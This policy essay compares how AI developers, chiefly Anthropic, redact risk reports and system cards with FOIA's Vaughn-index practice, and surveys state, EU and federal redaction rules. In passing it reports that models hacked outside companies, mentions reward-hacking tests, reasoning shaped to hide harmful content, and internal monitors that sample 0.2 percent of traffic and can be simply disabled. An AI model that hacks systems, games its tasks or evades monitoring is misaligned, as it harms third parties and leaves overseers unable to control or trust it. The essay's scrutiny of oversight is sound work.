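# Auditing redactions in AI safety disclosures: lessons from freedom of information law

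## What AI developers redact and why outsiders cannot easily check it

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents about the dangers of those systems, but they remove some passages first. They say a passage might help an attacker, expose a trade secret, identify a private person or breach a legal duty. Readers who cannot see the removed text cannot tell whether the reason holds. The same problem arose much earlier with government records. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless an exemption applies. Since 1973, courts and Congress have developed ways to test what agencies withhold, including written justifications for each deletion, release of the parts that are not exempt, and private review by a judge. Whether AI developers should copy these methods depends partly on how well they have worked on government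 records.

### The documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are examples.

When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the results of its tests on that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers pre-release safety tests, including tests for "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task through a trick instead of doing the task). It also assesses the models' alignment, meaning how far they pursue the aims their developer intended.

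A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for and which protections it will put in place if a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to its Transparency Hub.

In a risk report, a developer assesses how likely its models are to contribute to catastrophic harm and explains why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, along with its security controls and safeguards. Anthropic expects to issue a new one every three to six months. It called its 2025 pilot a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because the pilot described the risk as Anthropic saw it and did not claim to have reached a level of risk fixed in advance. A risk report is a long argument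 from evidence to a verdict such as "very low but not negligible", so a reader who lacks some of the evidence has to take part of the verdict on trust.

Nearly all the examples below come from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and marks the deletions in them. This makes it easier to examine and criticise than a developer that publishes less.

### Four ways of keeping information back

A marked redaction removes text but leaves a sign that text was there, so the reader learns that something is missing and roughly where, though sometimes little more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August as its second under the current policy, lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six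 of the ten controls and did not identify which six. Someone who relies on any one control, such as the rule that two people must approve access to the weights, therefore faces a six in ten chance that it has a hidden caveat. An attacker faces the same uncertainty, which is a fair reason for not identifying the six.

Readers cannot easily tell that a disclosure is missing something if the omission is unmarked. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. In August it disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic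 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic has since revised its February rating to "low". The company had not noticed the fault in February, so it was not hiding it, but the effect on readers was the same. The section looked complete but omitted a major weakness, which readers could not have found by checking the document's marked redactions.

A vague paraphrase describes its subject in words too general to test, though whether a paraphrase is too vague depends on what the reader needs it for. Anthropic's 2025 system card describes the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" together with private data from third parties, contractors, consenting users and the company itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on openness, gave Anthropic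 the point for disclosing how it acquires data. That seems right, since the passage names the methods. But a reader could not learn from it whether the mix included, for example, hazardous virology papers.

Finally, a developer can withhold an entire document. In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extra documentation on how it had ruled out a higher threshold of dangerous autonomy, along with an internal team's report on that evidence, and was publishing neither. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies. They complained that Anthropic had disclosed some information but had "yet to release the relevant logs" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In both cases, the public at least knows that the withheld documents or computer logs exist. If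 a developer never mentions a document, withholding it amounts to an omission.

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report gives two grounds for redacting text. The first is that the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, and the second is that it would expose commercially sensitive material without a public benefit large enough to make up for it. In April 2026 Anthropic used nearly the same statement in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The later wording is slightly broader because it drops "directly" and adds "proprietary" information to the commercial ground, but outsiders cannot tell whether the change affected any redactions.

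Commercial secrecy can cover training details that are central to a safety argument. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Part of the support came from three tests of the model's capacity for sabotage, all of which monitored the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. These tests are reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had applied "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in this text. It said it had shared further details with METR, but the public got only the general statement. To judge how much to discount the tests, readers would need to know how strong the pressure was and at what stage of training it applied. A rival would presumably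 want the same information, because training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

The February 2026 report contains a more complete redaction, listed in the table of contents as "7.7 [Appendix redacted]". Anthropic removed the title along with the text, so the entry does not disclose the subject. The appendix before it describes the company's levels of protection and the one after it covers the security of model weights, which suggests a security topic, but the position of an appendix is weak evidence. The length of the original is also unknown. The entries for 7.7 and 7.8 both point to page 100, which shows that the placeholder takes up less than a page but not how much text it replaced.

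In August 2026 Anthropic said it had redacted details of weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, according to the cybersecurity blog. The company monitors how its own staff and systems use its models, and it publicly conceded that the monitoring does not cover all use by AI agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Human attackers could find the details through a search engine, which is an ordinary reason to redact them. The concern about training data has little precedent outside AI. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so a future model could learn from a published risk report how to evade monitoring. The blogger considered the redaction reasonable but still counted it as a further gap in transparency.

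Anthropic did publish much about the same system, including the share of traffic that its monitors sample. They sampled 0.2 percent of one large category of internal traffic, and all the incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating occurred in that category. The figure is embarrassing and would be of some use to someone trying to evade the monitors, so its publication is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic cited security to hide whatever looked bad. That evidence is not conclusive, because outsiders cannot compare the published weaknesses with the hidden ones.

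A single reason for redaction can also serve both security and commercial interests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a reckless race between companies may accept this as a safety reason, but a company that cared only about its lead would want the same deletions, so outsiders cannot infer the motive even from an honest statement of the reason.

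### Why outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's commercial test requires comparing the harm of disclosure with its benefit to the public. The company that would suffer the harm makes this comparison, and the public cannot take part because people would need to know the text to judge its value to them. A developer may also gain from hiding a passage for reasons that appear in no policy, such as that it might alarm customers, attract a regulator or undercut the report's conclusion. None of this shows that developers abuse the power, but redactions can look the same whether a company is careful or evasive.

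Anthropic gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misalignment section of the August 2026 report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the model objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

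This is weak evidence of over-withholding, which means withholding information without justification under the stated rule. The reviewer was an Anthropic model assessing other Anthropic products, a conflict of interest disclosed at the start of the review. But the model had read the redacted text, which the public had not, and Anthropic chose to publish its objection. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but the redacted incident was not one of the two. Readers now know that an important incident exists and that a shortened account might have been possible, but they still cannot find out whether Anthropic was right to remove all of it.

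Publishing everything would end the uncertainty but do too much harm. A full list of the ways to switch off a monitoring system would help anyone who wants to do so, and a detailed account of training methods would help competitors, some of whom may take less care. Developers would also have a strong motive to stop writing candid reports. Outsiders lack a way to check redactions without the hidden text being made public. Anthropic has moved toward providing one by showing unredacted text to outside reviewers such as METR, while American law has dealt with the problem in another way.

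### What FOIA does

Congress passed FOIA in 1966. It replaced a provision that let agencies keep records confidential "for good cause" and gave a disappointed requester no route to court. Under FOIA any person may ask a federal agency for its records. The requester can be a journalist, a company or a foreign citizen, and does not have to explain why they want the material. (There is a narrow exception for foreign governments that apply to intelligence agencies.)

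The agency must release what the requester asked for unless one of the statute's nine exemptions lets it withhold the information. Several exemptions resemble the reasons AI developers give for redacting. They cover properly classified national security information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the agency, personal privacy, and certain law-enforcement records, including some that would help people get around the law. No exemption allows an agency to withhold information just because it is embarrassing. The important difference from Anthropic's two grounds is that Congress wrote the exemptions and an agency cannot add to them, whereas a developer writes its own grounds for redaction and can reword them between reports.

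A requester who thinks an agency has withheld too much can sue, and the statute then places the burden of proof on the agency. In most lawsuits the plaintiff has that burden. That rule would be unworkable here, because the agency has the withheld text, while the requester would have to prove that a passage they had never read fell outside every exemption.

The court also decides the question afresh, or *de novo*. When someone challenges an ordinary agency decision, such as a permit or a safety rule, the judge usually gives the agency some latitude and asks whether it acted reasonably. In a FOIA case, the judge is supposed to decide independently whether the exemption applies. The Senate committee that reported the bill feared that under any weaker standard, courts would simply approve whatever agencies chose to withhold.

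FOIA applies to federal agencies, not companies, so nobody can use it to make Anthropic release appendix 7.7. If a developer gives a document to a federal agency, FOIA may cover the agency's copy, but the exemption for confidential commercial information may then protect much of it. Some newer laws require developers to explain their redactions, but they do not give the public FOIA's right to demand records. The comparison between agencies and AI developers is therefore about methods, not legal rights.

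The exchange between Congress and Anthropic illustrates how much the missing rights matter. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23 and whether anyone had collected the network logs, which Anthropic's reply had not addressed. Without a committee subpoena, the members of Congress could only write again, whereas a FOIA requester could have asked a judge to review an agency's refusal.

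Agencies and developers also differ in why they create the documents, which affects how far the methods will transfer. An agency produces most of its records in the course of its work, and it cannot escape FOIA by declining to publish them. Much of a developer's risk report exists because the company chose to write it for the public. If outsiders demand justification for marked redactions but not for omissions, the developer's easiest response is to leave awkward passages out of the draft.

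## Laws and company policies on redacting safety disclosures

Developers no longer write all the rules on redaction themselves. California has regulated it since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and most large developers have signed a European Union code of practice that covers it. Neither California nor New York lets an ordinary reader challenge a redaction in court, as a FOIA requester can. The rules differ widely on what a developer may remove, how much it must explain, who gets the full text, who can object, and what the penalties are for a breach.

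### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls "large" frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports.

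A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive. But much commercially sensitive information may qualify as a trade secret. California's Civil Code treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Most unpublished training methods would probably meet that definition.

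The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction in the published document, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The reason for hiding a passage can therefore also justify giving little explanation. A company that redacts a description of a security weakness may argue, sometimes correctly, that even naming the affected system would help an attacker. The statute sets no minimum for the explanation, such as a separate entry for each deletion or an estimate of its length, so a developer could try to meet the duty with one general sentence at the front of a report.

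The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not have to give it to anyone. SB 53 does not require any official to compare the public version with the full one. A reader who suspects that a developer has withheld too much can complain to the state Attorney General, who alone can sue.

The penalty clause does not mention redaction, so an Attorney General who suspected that a redaction was unjustified would also need a legal argument for penalizing it. The clause applies when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The most natural argument is that a document with unjustified redactions is not compliant. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company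 at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for a bigger one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to explain their redactions, but the clause sets no penalty for these developers.

It is also unclear which documents the rule covers. SB 53 regulates redactions in documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute, but it requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer can leave sensitive material out of a summary and so have nothing to redact. A longer, voluntary report may fall outside the clause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. This suggests that it may not consider its risk reports, with their redacted appendix and hidden caveats, to be covered by the clause. A court might disagree, especially if a developer had used such a report to provide a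 required summary, which the law allows.

The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have made developers publish a redacted safety protocol and send the same version to the Attorney General. Developers would have had to give the Attorney General the full text on request. An outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year. The bill allowed redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and information that the law makes confidential, but it did not require developers to explain them to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Legislature's later bill, SB 53, added a requirement to explain redactions publicly but dropped the Attorney General's power to request the full text and check those explanations.

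SB 1047 also offered a more useful remedy than SB 53, which provides only for a fine. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction, and a judge might have ordered the developer to restore the redacted passage. Few bad redactions would have led to a fine, because the bill reserved fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. An early draft of SB 53 kept part of SB 1047's outside scrutiny, with yearly audits from 2030 and a summary for the Attorney General, according to the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Legislature removed the audits before passing the bill.

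SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. The public cannot request these filings or whistleblower reports, because all are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers each filing as a whole, so officials do not have to separate harmless passages from dangerous ones. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the governor anonymised and aggregated information about incidents each year. It has no similar duty for the internal-use summaries, even though risks may first appear during internal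 use, which outsiders can see least.

### New York

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047. It would have given the public a redacted safety protocol and let the state Attorney General obtain the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same grounds for redaction as SB 53, qualified duty to describe "character and justification" and five-year retention period. As in California, nobody outside the company automatically receives the unredacted text.

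The penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek them. The law expressly creates no right for private parties to sue.

New York requires a safety framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. California does not use those words, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. This difference may matter more than the larger fines, because a developer that replaced an awkward passage with a vague paraphrase would find that harder to defend in New York, at least in its framework. The transparency reports, where the risk assessments appear, still need only summaries.

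New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law and write regulations. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, and the statute's example is requiring safety frameworks to be sent to the office. New York could therefore use regulations to provide an official reader for the frameworks, which the statute does not do. The law is not yet in force, so it is unknown whether New York will do this.

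Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law, and the exemption still applies if the office passes a filing to another government body. The exemption refers to assessments filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. New York probably borrowed California's structure, moved the duty and forgot to change the reference. A requester could argue that the assessments are therefore not exempt, though a court might well read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it.

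Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states.

### The European Union

The EU's system gives a regulator more information than any American official gets, though the public may see less. The EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

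A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter gives the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each covered model. It may redact the model report only if national security law requires it to. It has to publish only summarised versions of these documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and material that would weaken its safety or security measures, and the chapter does not require it to explain what it removed.

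The AI Office could compare the public summary with the full report, but the chapter does not require it to rule on the differences. From August 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are far larger than the American ones. But the Act does not itself require developers to publish their risk assessments, so a fine for cutting too much from a public summary seems unlikely.

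The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these filings. EU citizens and residents can still request a document under the general regulation on access to the EU institutions' documents, and they can go to court if the Commission refuses. The Commission may withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A requester would probably struggle to obtain a model report this way. Still, the test includes the public interest, unlike the blanket exemptions in California and New York.

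### What the companies promise

Anthropic's current redaction rules are in section 3.5 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company says it will "aim to minimize redactions" and gives four reasons for making them: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy.

These grounds are broader than California's. The first includes contractual obligations to third parties, so Anthropic can create a reason to redact by signing a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 allows redactions to comply with federal or state law, which does not include private contracts. The intellectual property ground covers "other confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. Anthropic also writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so its list does not rule out other reasons, as FOIA's exemptions do.

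Section 3.5 also omits the comparison of commercial harm with public benefit that Anthropic had included in its earlier reports. Under another part of the policy, Anthropic must in some circumstances use outside reviewers, who judge whether the redactions reasonably balance the two.

Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. It says only that it will "aim to give a brief justification", and warns that in many cases this will be "very high-level". A placeholder like the one for appendix 7.7 of the February report would satisfy the promise while giving the reader almost no information. The promise also does not cover omissions.

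Anthropic gives the full report to more people than the American statutes require. At least 200 employees receive it, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. But the policy is voluntary and sets no penalty for a breach. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, but if Anthropic's framework under that law is one of its separate compliance documents, the Attorney General may be unable to use SB 53 to enforce section 3.5 of the policy.

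The other large developers had less to say on the subject in the 2025 versions of their frameworks:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows the company to redact or summarise its published test results and safeguards where necessary, and it gives intellectual property and safety as examples.
- xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) names public safety, national security and intellectual property as grounds. xAI may give unredacted versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies, but it does not promise to.
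- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) deals mainly with what the company would tell governments about a dangerous model, subject to confidentiality, and has no procedure for redacting public reports.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) has no such procedure either.

None of the four companies committed in those documents to marking or justifying each redaction. SB 53 now requires all four to do some of this, at least in the documents it mandates. Readers may have to rely on a company's usual redaction practices for anything longer it chooses to publish.

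### Proposals in Congress

Congress is considering three main frontier AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reported that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had sponsored that bill, has since issued a revision without Obernolte's formal support. The July bill would have displaced California's, New York's and Illinois's laws in the areas it covered, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, whereas the revision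 leaves stronger state laws standing, as Hashim and colleagues noted. The revision may also have changed the July bill's redaction clauses, but those clauses are worth examining because they go further than either state statute.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer that redacted its transparency report to explain the redaction, without the qualification that lets developers explain less under California law. The developer would have to keep the removed information for at least five years from publication and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the official in charge of the new system. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have received an unredacted copy only on request. The Under Secretary could also write regulations on what counts as an adequate justification.

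However, the July bill adds a troubling ground for redaction. Besides trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance, a developer could redact text to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The bill does not define this phrase, which could describe nearly any safeguard, and describing safeguards is much of a risk report's purpose. The Under Secretary would see the redacted text, but the public might lose more information than it does under SB 53.

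The bill is also inconsistent about how much of an audit report the government would see. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks. One clause gives federal officials access to a redacted version of the report, but under the general rule on redactions, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy.

The bill's procedure for challenging redactions would apply only to the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to hire a licensed private body, an independent verification organisation, to assess their handling of catastrophic risk. The developer would publish each assessment, with redactions only where "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction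 they considered overbroad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper and could read the full report in private. The bill calls this *in camera* review, a term used by courts, although no judge would take part.

The bill does not specify what happens after a decision against the developer. A developer that left an improper redaction in place would probably be violating the duty to publish. The penalty for that is up to $1 million per day of violation, and the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. Members of the public could not request a review. The procedure also would not cover a developer's own transparency reports, which are closer to the system cards and risk reports that people now read.

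The July bill would exempt the verification organisations' reports and supporting material from FOIA, but not the unredacted transparency reports that developers would send under a separate section. A requester could therefore ask the Commerce Department for one. The department could often rely on the exemption for confidential commercial information, but it would have to justify withholding each passage, before a judge if necessary. No agency has to do this for the filings that California and New York exempt.

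The other two proposals differ mainly in who examines the models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the assessments. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. It is still a discussion draft. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator who tests a model learns things that the public report may omit, but this helps readers only if the evaluator can also see the full report and is free to object to what the company removed.

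### Who checks a redaction

Of the rules now in force in California, the EU and these companies, only Anthropic's voluntary policy names someone to judge whether a redaction was justified, and Anthropic selects that reviewer. The July FRONTIER bill would give this task to the Under Secretary, but only for verification reports. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full text but would not have required anyone to review it. The EU's AI Office receives full reports but has no stated duty to check the public versions. California and New York each name an enforcer but leave the full text with the developer.

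| Rule | Grounds for redaction | Explanation to the public | Who gets the full text | Who can challenge | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Required, as far as the ground permits | Nobody; the developer keeps it for five years | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | None required | Auditor; Attorney General on request | State Attorney General | Injunction; fines only where harm occurred or was imminent |
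| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU Act and Code | Safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | None required | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act; doubtful for public summaries |
| Anthropic policy 3.4 (voluntary) | Law and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, others | Existence always; brief reason as an aim | At least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases | Outside reviewers and staff, without power to compel release | None |
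| FRONTIER Act, July text (since revised) | SB 53's grounds plus "risk-prevention mechanisms"; also privacy in verification reports | Required | Under Secretary | Federal and participating state officials | $1 million per violation per day |

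## A written justification for each redaction

California and New York require developers to explain their redactions but set no minimum for the explanation. Federal agencies that defend their redactions in court under FOIA face a stricter rule and generally have to file a Vaughn index, a list of each withheld item with the exemption claimed and the reason it applies. The index comes from a 1973 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rather than from the statute. That court's rulings carry unusual weight because it oversees the vast majority of FOIA litigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

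### Vaughn v. Rosen

Robert Vaughn, a law professor studying the Civil Service Commission, asked for its evaluations of how particular federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, citing three exemptions, which covered internal rules and practices, memoranda within or between agencies, and personnel files whose release would invade someone's privacy. When Vaughn sued, the government's only evidence about the contents of the evaluations was an affidavit (a sworn written statement) from the director of the bureau that wrote them. The director gave the opinion that the evaluations were exempt but said almost nothing about what was in them. The trial judge ruled for the government.

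In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because it saw two problems with deciding it this way. One was that Vaughn could not properly dispute the government's claims about the evaluations, because he had never read them. When the government said they contained personal information, he could not deny it or show that the personal details were easy to separate from the rest. He could argue only that the privacy exemption was narrow and that reports on agency management seemed unlikely to contain much private information.

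The other problem was that a judge reading the evaluations privately would have no opponent there to point out the weak claims, and the evaluations appeared to run to many hundreds of pages. Part of a document might be exempt and the rest not, so the judge would have to check passage by passage. If the loser appealed, three more judges would have to repeat the search.

The court also thought that the existing procedure rewarded agencies for claiming too much. An agency lost little by refusing a request, whereas releasing records could embarrass it and set a precedent for later requests. It could claim the broadest exemptions for the most material and leave the sorting to someone else, an attitude the court summed up as "Let the court decide!" If there were enough documents, an agency might even show the judge a few clearly exempt pages and persuade them that the rest were similar. A frontier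 AI developer has much the same incentives, and usually no judge reviews its redactions.

As a remedy, the court required the agency itself to analyse the documents in manageable segments, specify which portions it considered exempt, and link each reason to the passage it covered. The lawyers could then drop the portions nobody disputed, and the judge could rule on the rest one at a time. For a very large collection, the judge could appoint a special master, an outside expert, to read the material and evaluate the agency's claims. The court conceded that this might be "a substantial burden" for agencies, but hoped they would lighten it by releasing more in the first place.

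When an agency published its own legal opinions, policy statements or staff manuals, FOIA already required it to explain "fully in writing" each deletion of details that identified a person. Risk reports are more like those publications than like the evaluations Vaughn requested, because the developer chooses the deletions before anyone asks for the document.

### What an entry must contain

The D.C. Circuit gave a fuller account of a proper entry in *King v. United States Department of Justice* (1987). Cynthia King was writing a biography of her mother-in-law, Carol King, a civil rights lawyer whom the FBI had investigated from 1941 until her death in 1952 without ever bringing a charge. The FBI's file had 1,665 pages. It released 1,500 of them, most with names or substantial passages deleted. For each deletion that the FBI defended on national security grounds, the court required it to:

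1. identify the document by its type and its location among the requested records
2. state that it was claiming the national security exemption
3. describe the deleted text, with as much information as possible short of defeating the exemption's purpose
4. explain how the text fell within a category of information that the president's rules allowed officials to classify
5. explain how disclosure would cause the required degree of harm.

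A reader needs to know a redaction's location to tell which argument is missing material. Anthropic's placeholder for appendix 7.7 gives the location and almost nothing else.

An agency that must name the exemption for each redaction has to decide which one applies. The Civil Service Commission had claimed three exemptions for entire documents, and the court in Vaughn's case called it "preposterous" to contend that all the information was equally exempt under all three. AI developers can also blend their reasons. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's October 2026 assessment, for example, could be commercial, safety-related or both. An index would have required Anthropic to give the reason for each redaction separately.

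FOIA's duty to describe the redacted text has a limit much like the one in SB 53. This limit is tolerable for FOIA requesters because a judge decides whether the agency has described as much as it safely could. In *King*, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the FBI's descriptions were general because its categories were broad, not because it was protecting a secret. SB 53 provides no routine check of this kind.

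Agencies also have to show that releasing the information would cause harm, in addition to showing that it falls within an exempt category. California lets developers redact information such as a description of a security flaw, but publishing that description may harm nobody if the developer repaired the flaw a year ago. Every document in the FBI's King file was at least 35 years old, and the court held that the trial judge had been wrong to simply accept the FBI's view that the information was as sensitive as ever.

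Courts call an entry "conclusory" if it claims an exemption without giving facts that would let anyone judge the claim. In *King*, the court repeated its test from *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), which requires an agency to give "a relatively detailed justification" and match each reason to a particular part of the document. An entry fails if it just repeats the words of the statute, or if it lists possible harms, however long the list, that the agency would have listed for anything else in the category. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, cited the same reasoning in *Wiener v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, where it reversed a ruling for the FBI partly because the bureau's public affidavits were inadequate.

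Small differences in wording can decide whether a judge accepts an index entry. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Government Accountability Oversight v. SEC* (2025), the judge accepted the Securities and Exchange Commission's explanation that releasing staff evaluations of a specific rulemaking could slow the process and confuse the public. Three other index entries referred only to "various rulemakings", and the judge found them too general.

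Judges sometimes accept poorly drafted justifications when the harm from disclosure is obvious. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Rudometkin v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Circuit in June 2025 accepted statements with "the flavor of the boilerplate" about confidential discussions of who should fill a high-ranking military position. The court thought anyone could see why such discussions needed to be private.

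An index mainly tests whether an explanation is specific, and a specific explanation can be false. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, a court can rule for an agency on its written declarations alone if they are detailed and nothing in the record contradicts them or suggests bad faith. A requester's speculation cannot overcome the presumption that officials are honest, and judges defer further to an agency's predictions about national security. Officials sign these declarations under penalty of perjury. A developer's published index would carry no such penalty unless a law imposed one, though SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover some false entries.

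### Codes and categories

When a file would need thousands of entries, an agency may save work by using a coded index. According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, the agency divides an exemption into categories, writes a rationale for each, and marks the matching code on the documents.

The FBI tried to justify each deletion in the King file with a four-character code beside it. The first two characters stood for the exemption, the third for a category in the president's classification order, such as intelligence methods, and the last for a statement in an accompanying catalogue. The FBI agent who submitted it called the system "a vast improvement over previous formats". The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the catalogue was so general that a reader learned little more from it than from the words around the deletion, and documents withheld in full had no surrounding words. A judge would also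 have had to sift through 1,500 pages to match the reasons to the passages.

Yet the court accepted a similar code for the FBI's privacy claims, which concerned suspects, informants, investigators and other people in the file. Informants have much the same interest in staying anonymous, so one explanation can fairly cover them all, whereas secrets about intelligence methods vary more. The court had no objection to codes as long as the explanation fitted each deletion it covered.

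A categorical index describes groups of records without listing every item. Agencies use it mostly for open law enforcement investigations, where an itemised list could show a suspect how much the investigators have found.

A code would work well for contractors' names in a risk report but badly for security weaknesses. The label "cybersecurity" might fit all of Anthropic's hidden caveats on six of its ten controls for model weights, even if one were a brief exception for a single machine and another let an employee copy the weights unobserved. Readers would want to know whether any caveat was as serious as the second.

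### When the index would reveal the secret

An ordinary index of those caveats would create another problem, because the locations in its entries would identify the six controls. Under *King*, an agency may write one entry for several deletions if the particulars are identical and the entry refers to each deletion. A developer could adapt this by writing one entry for all six caveats, leaving out the references, and describing the most serious caveat in general terms.

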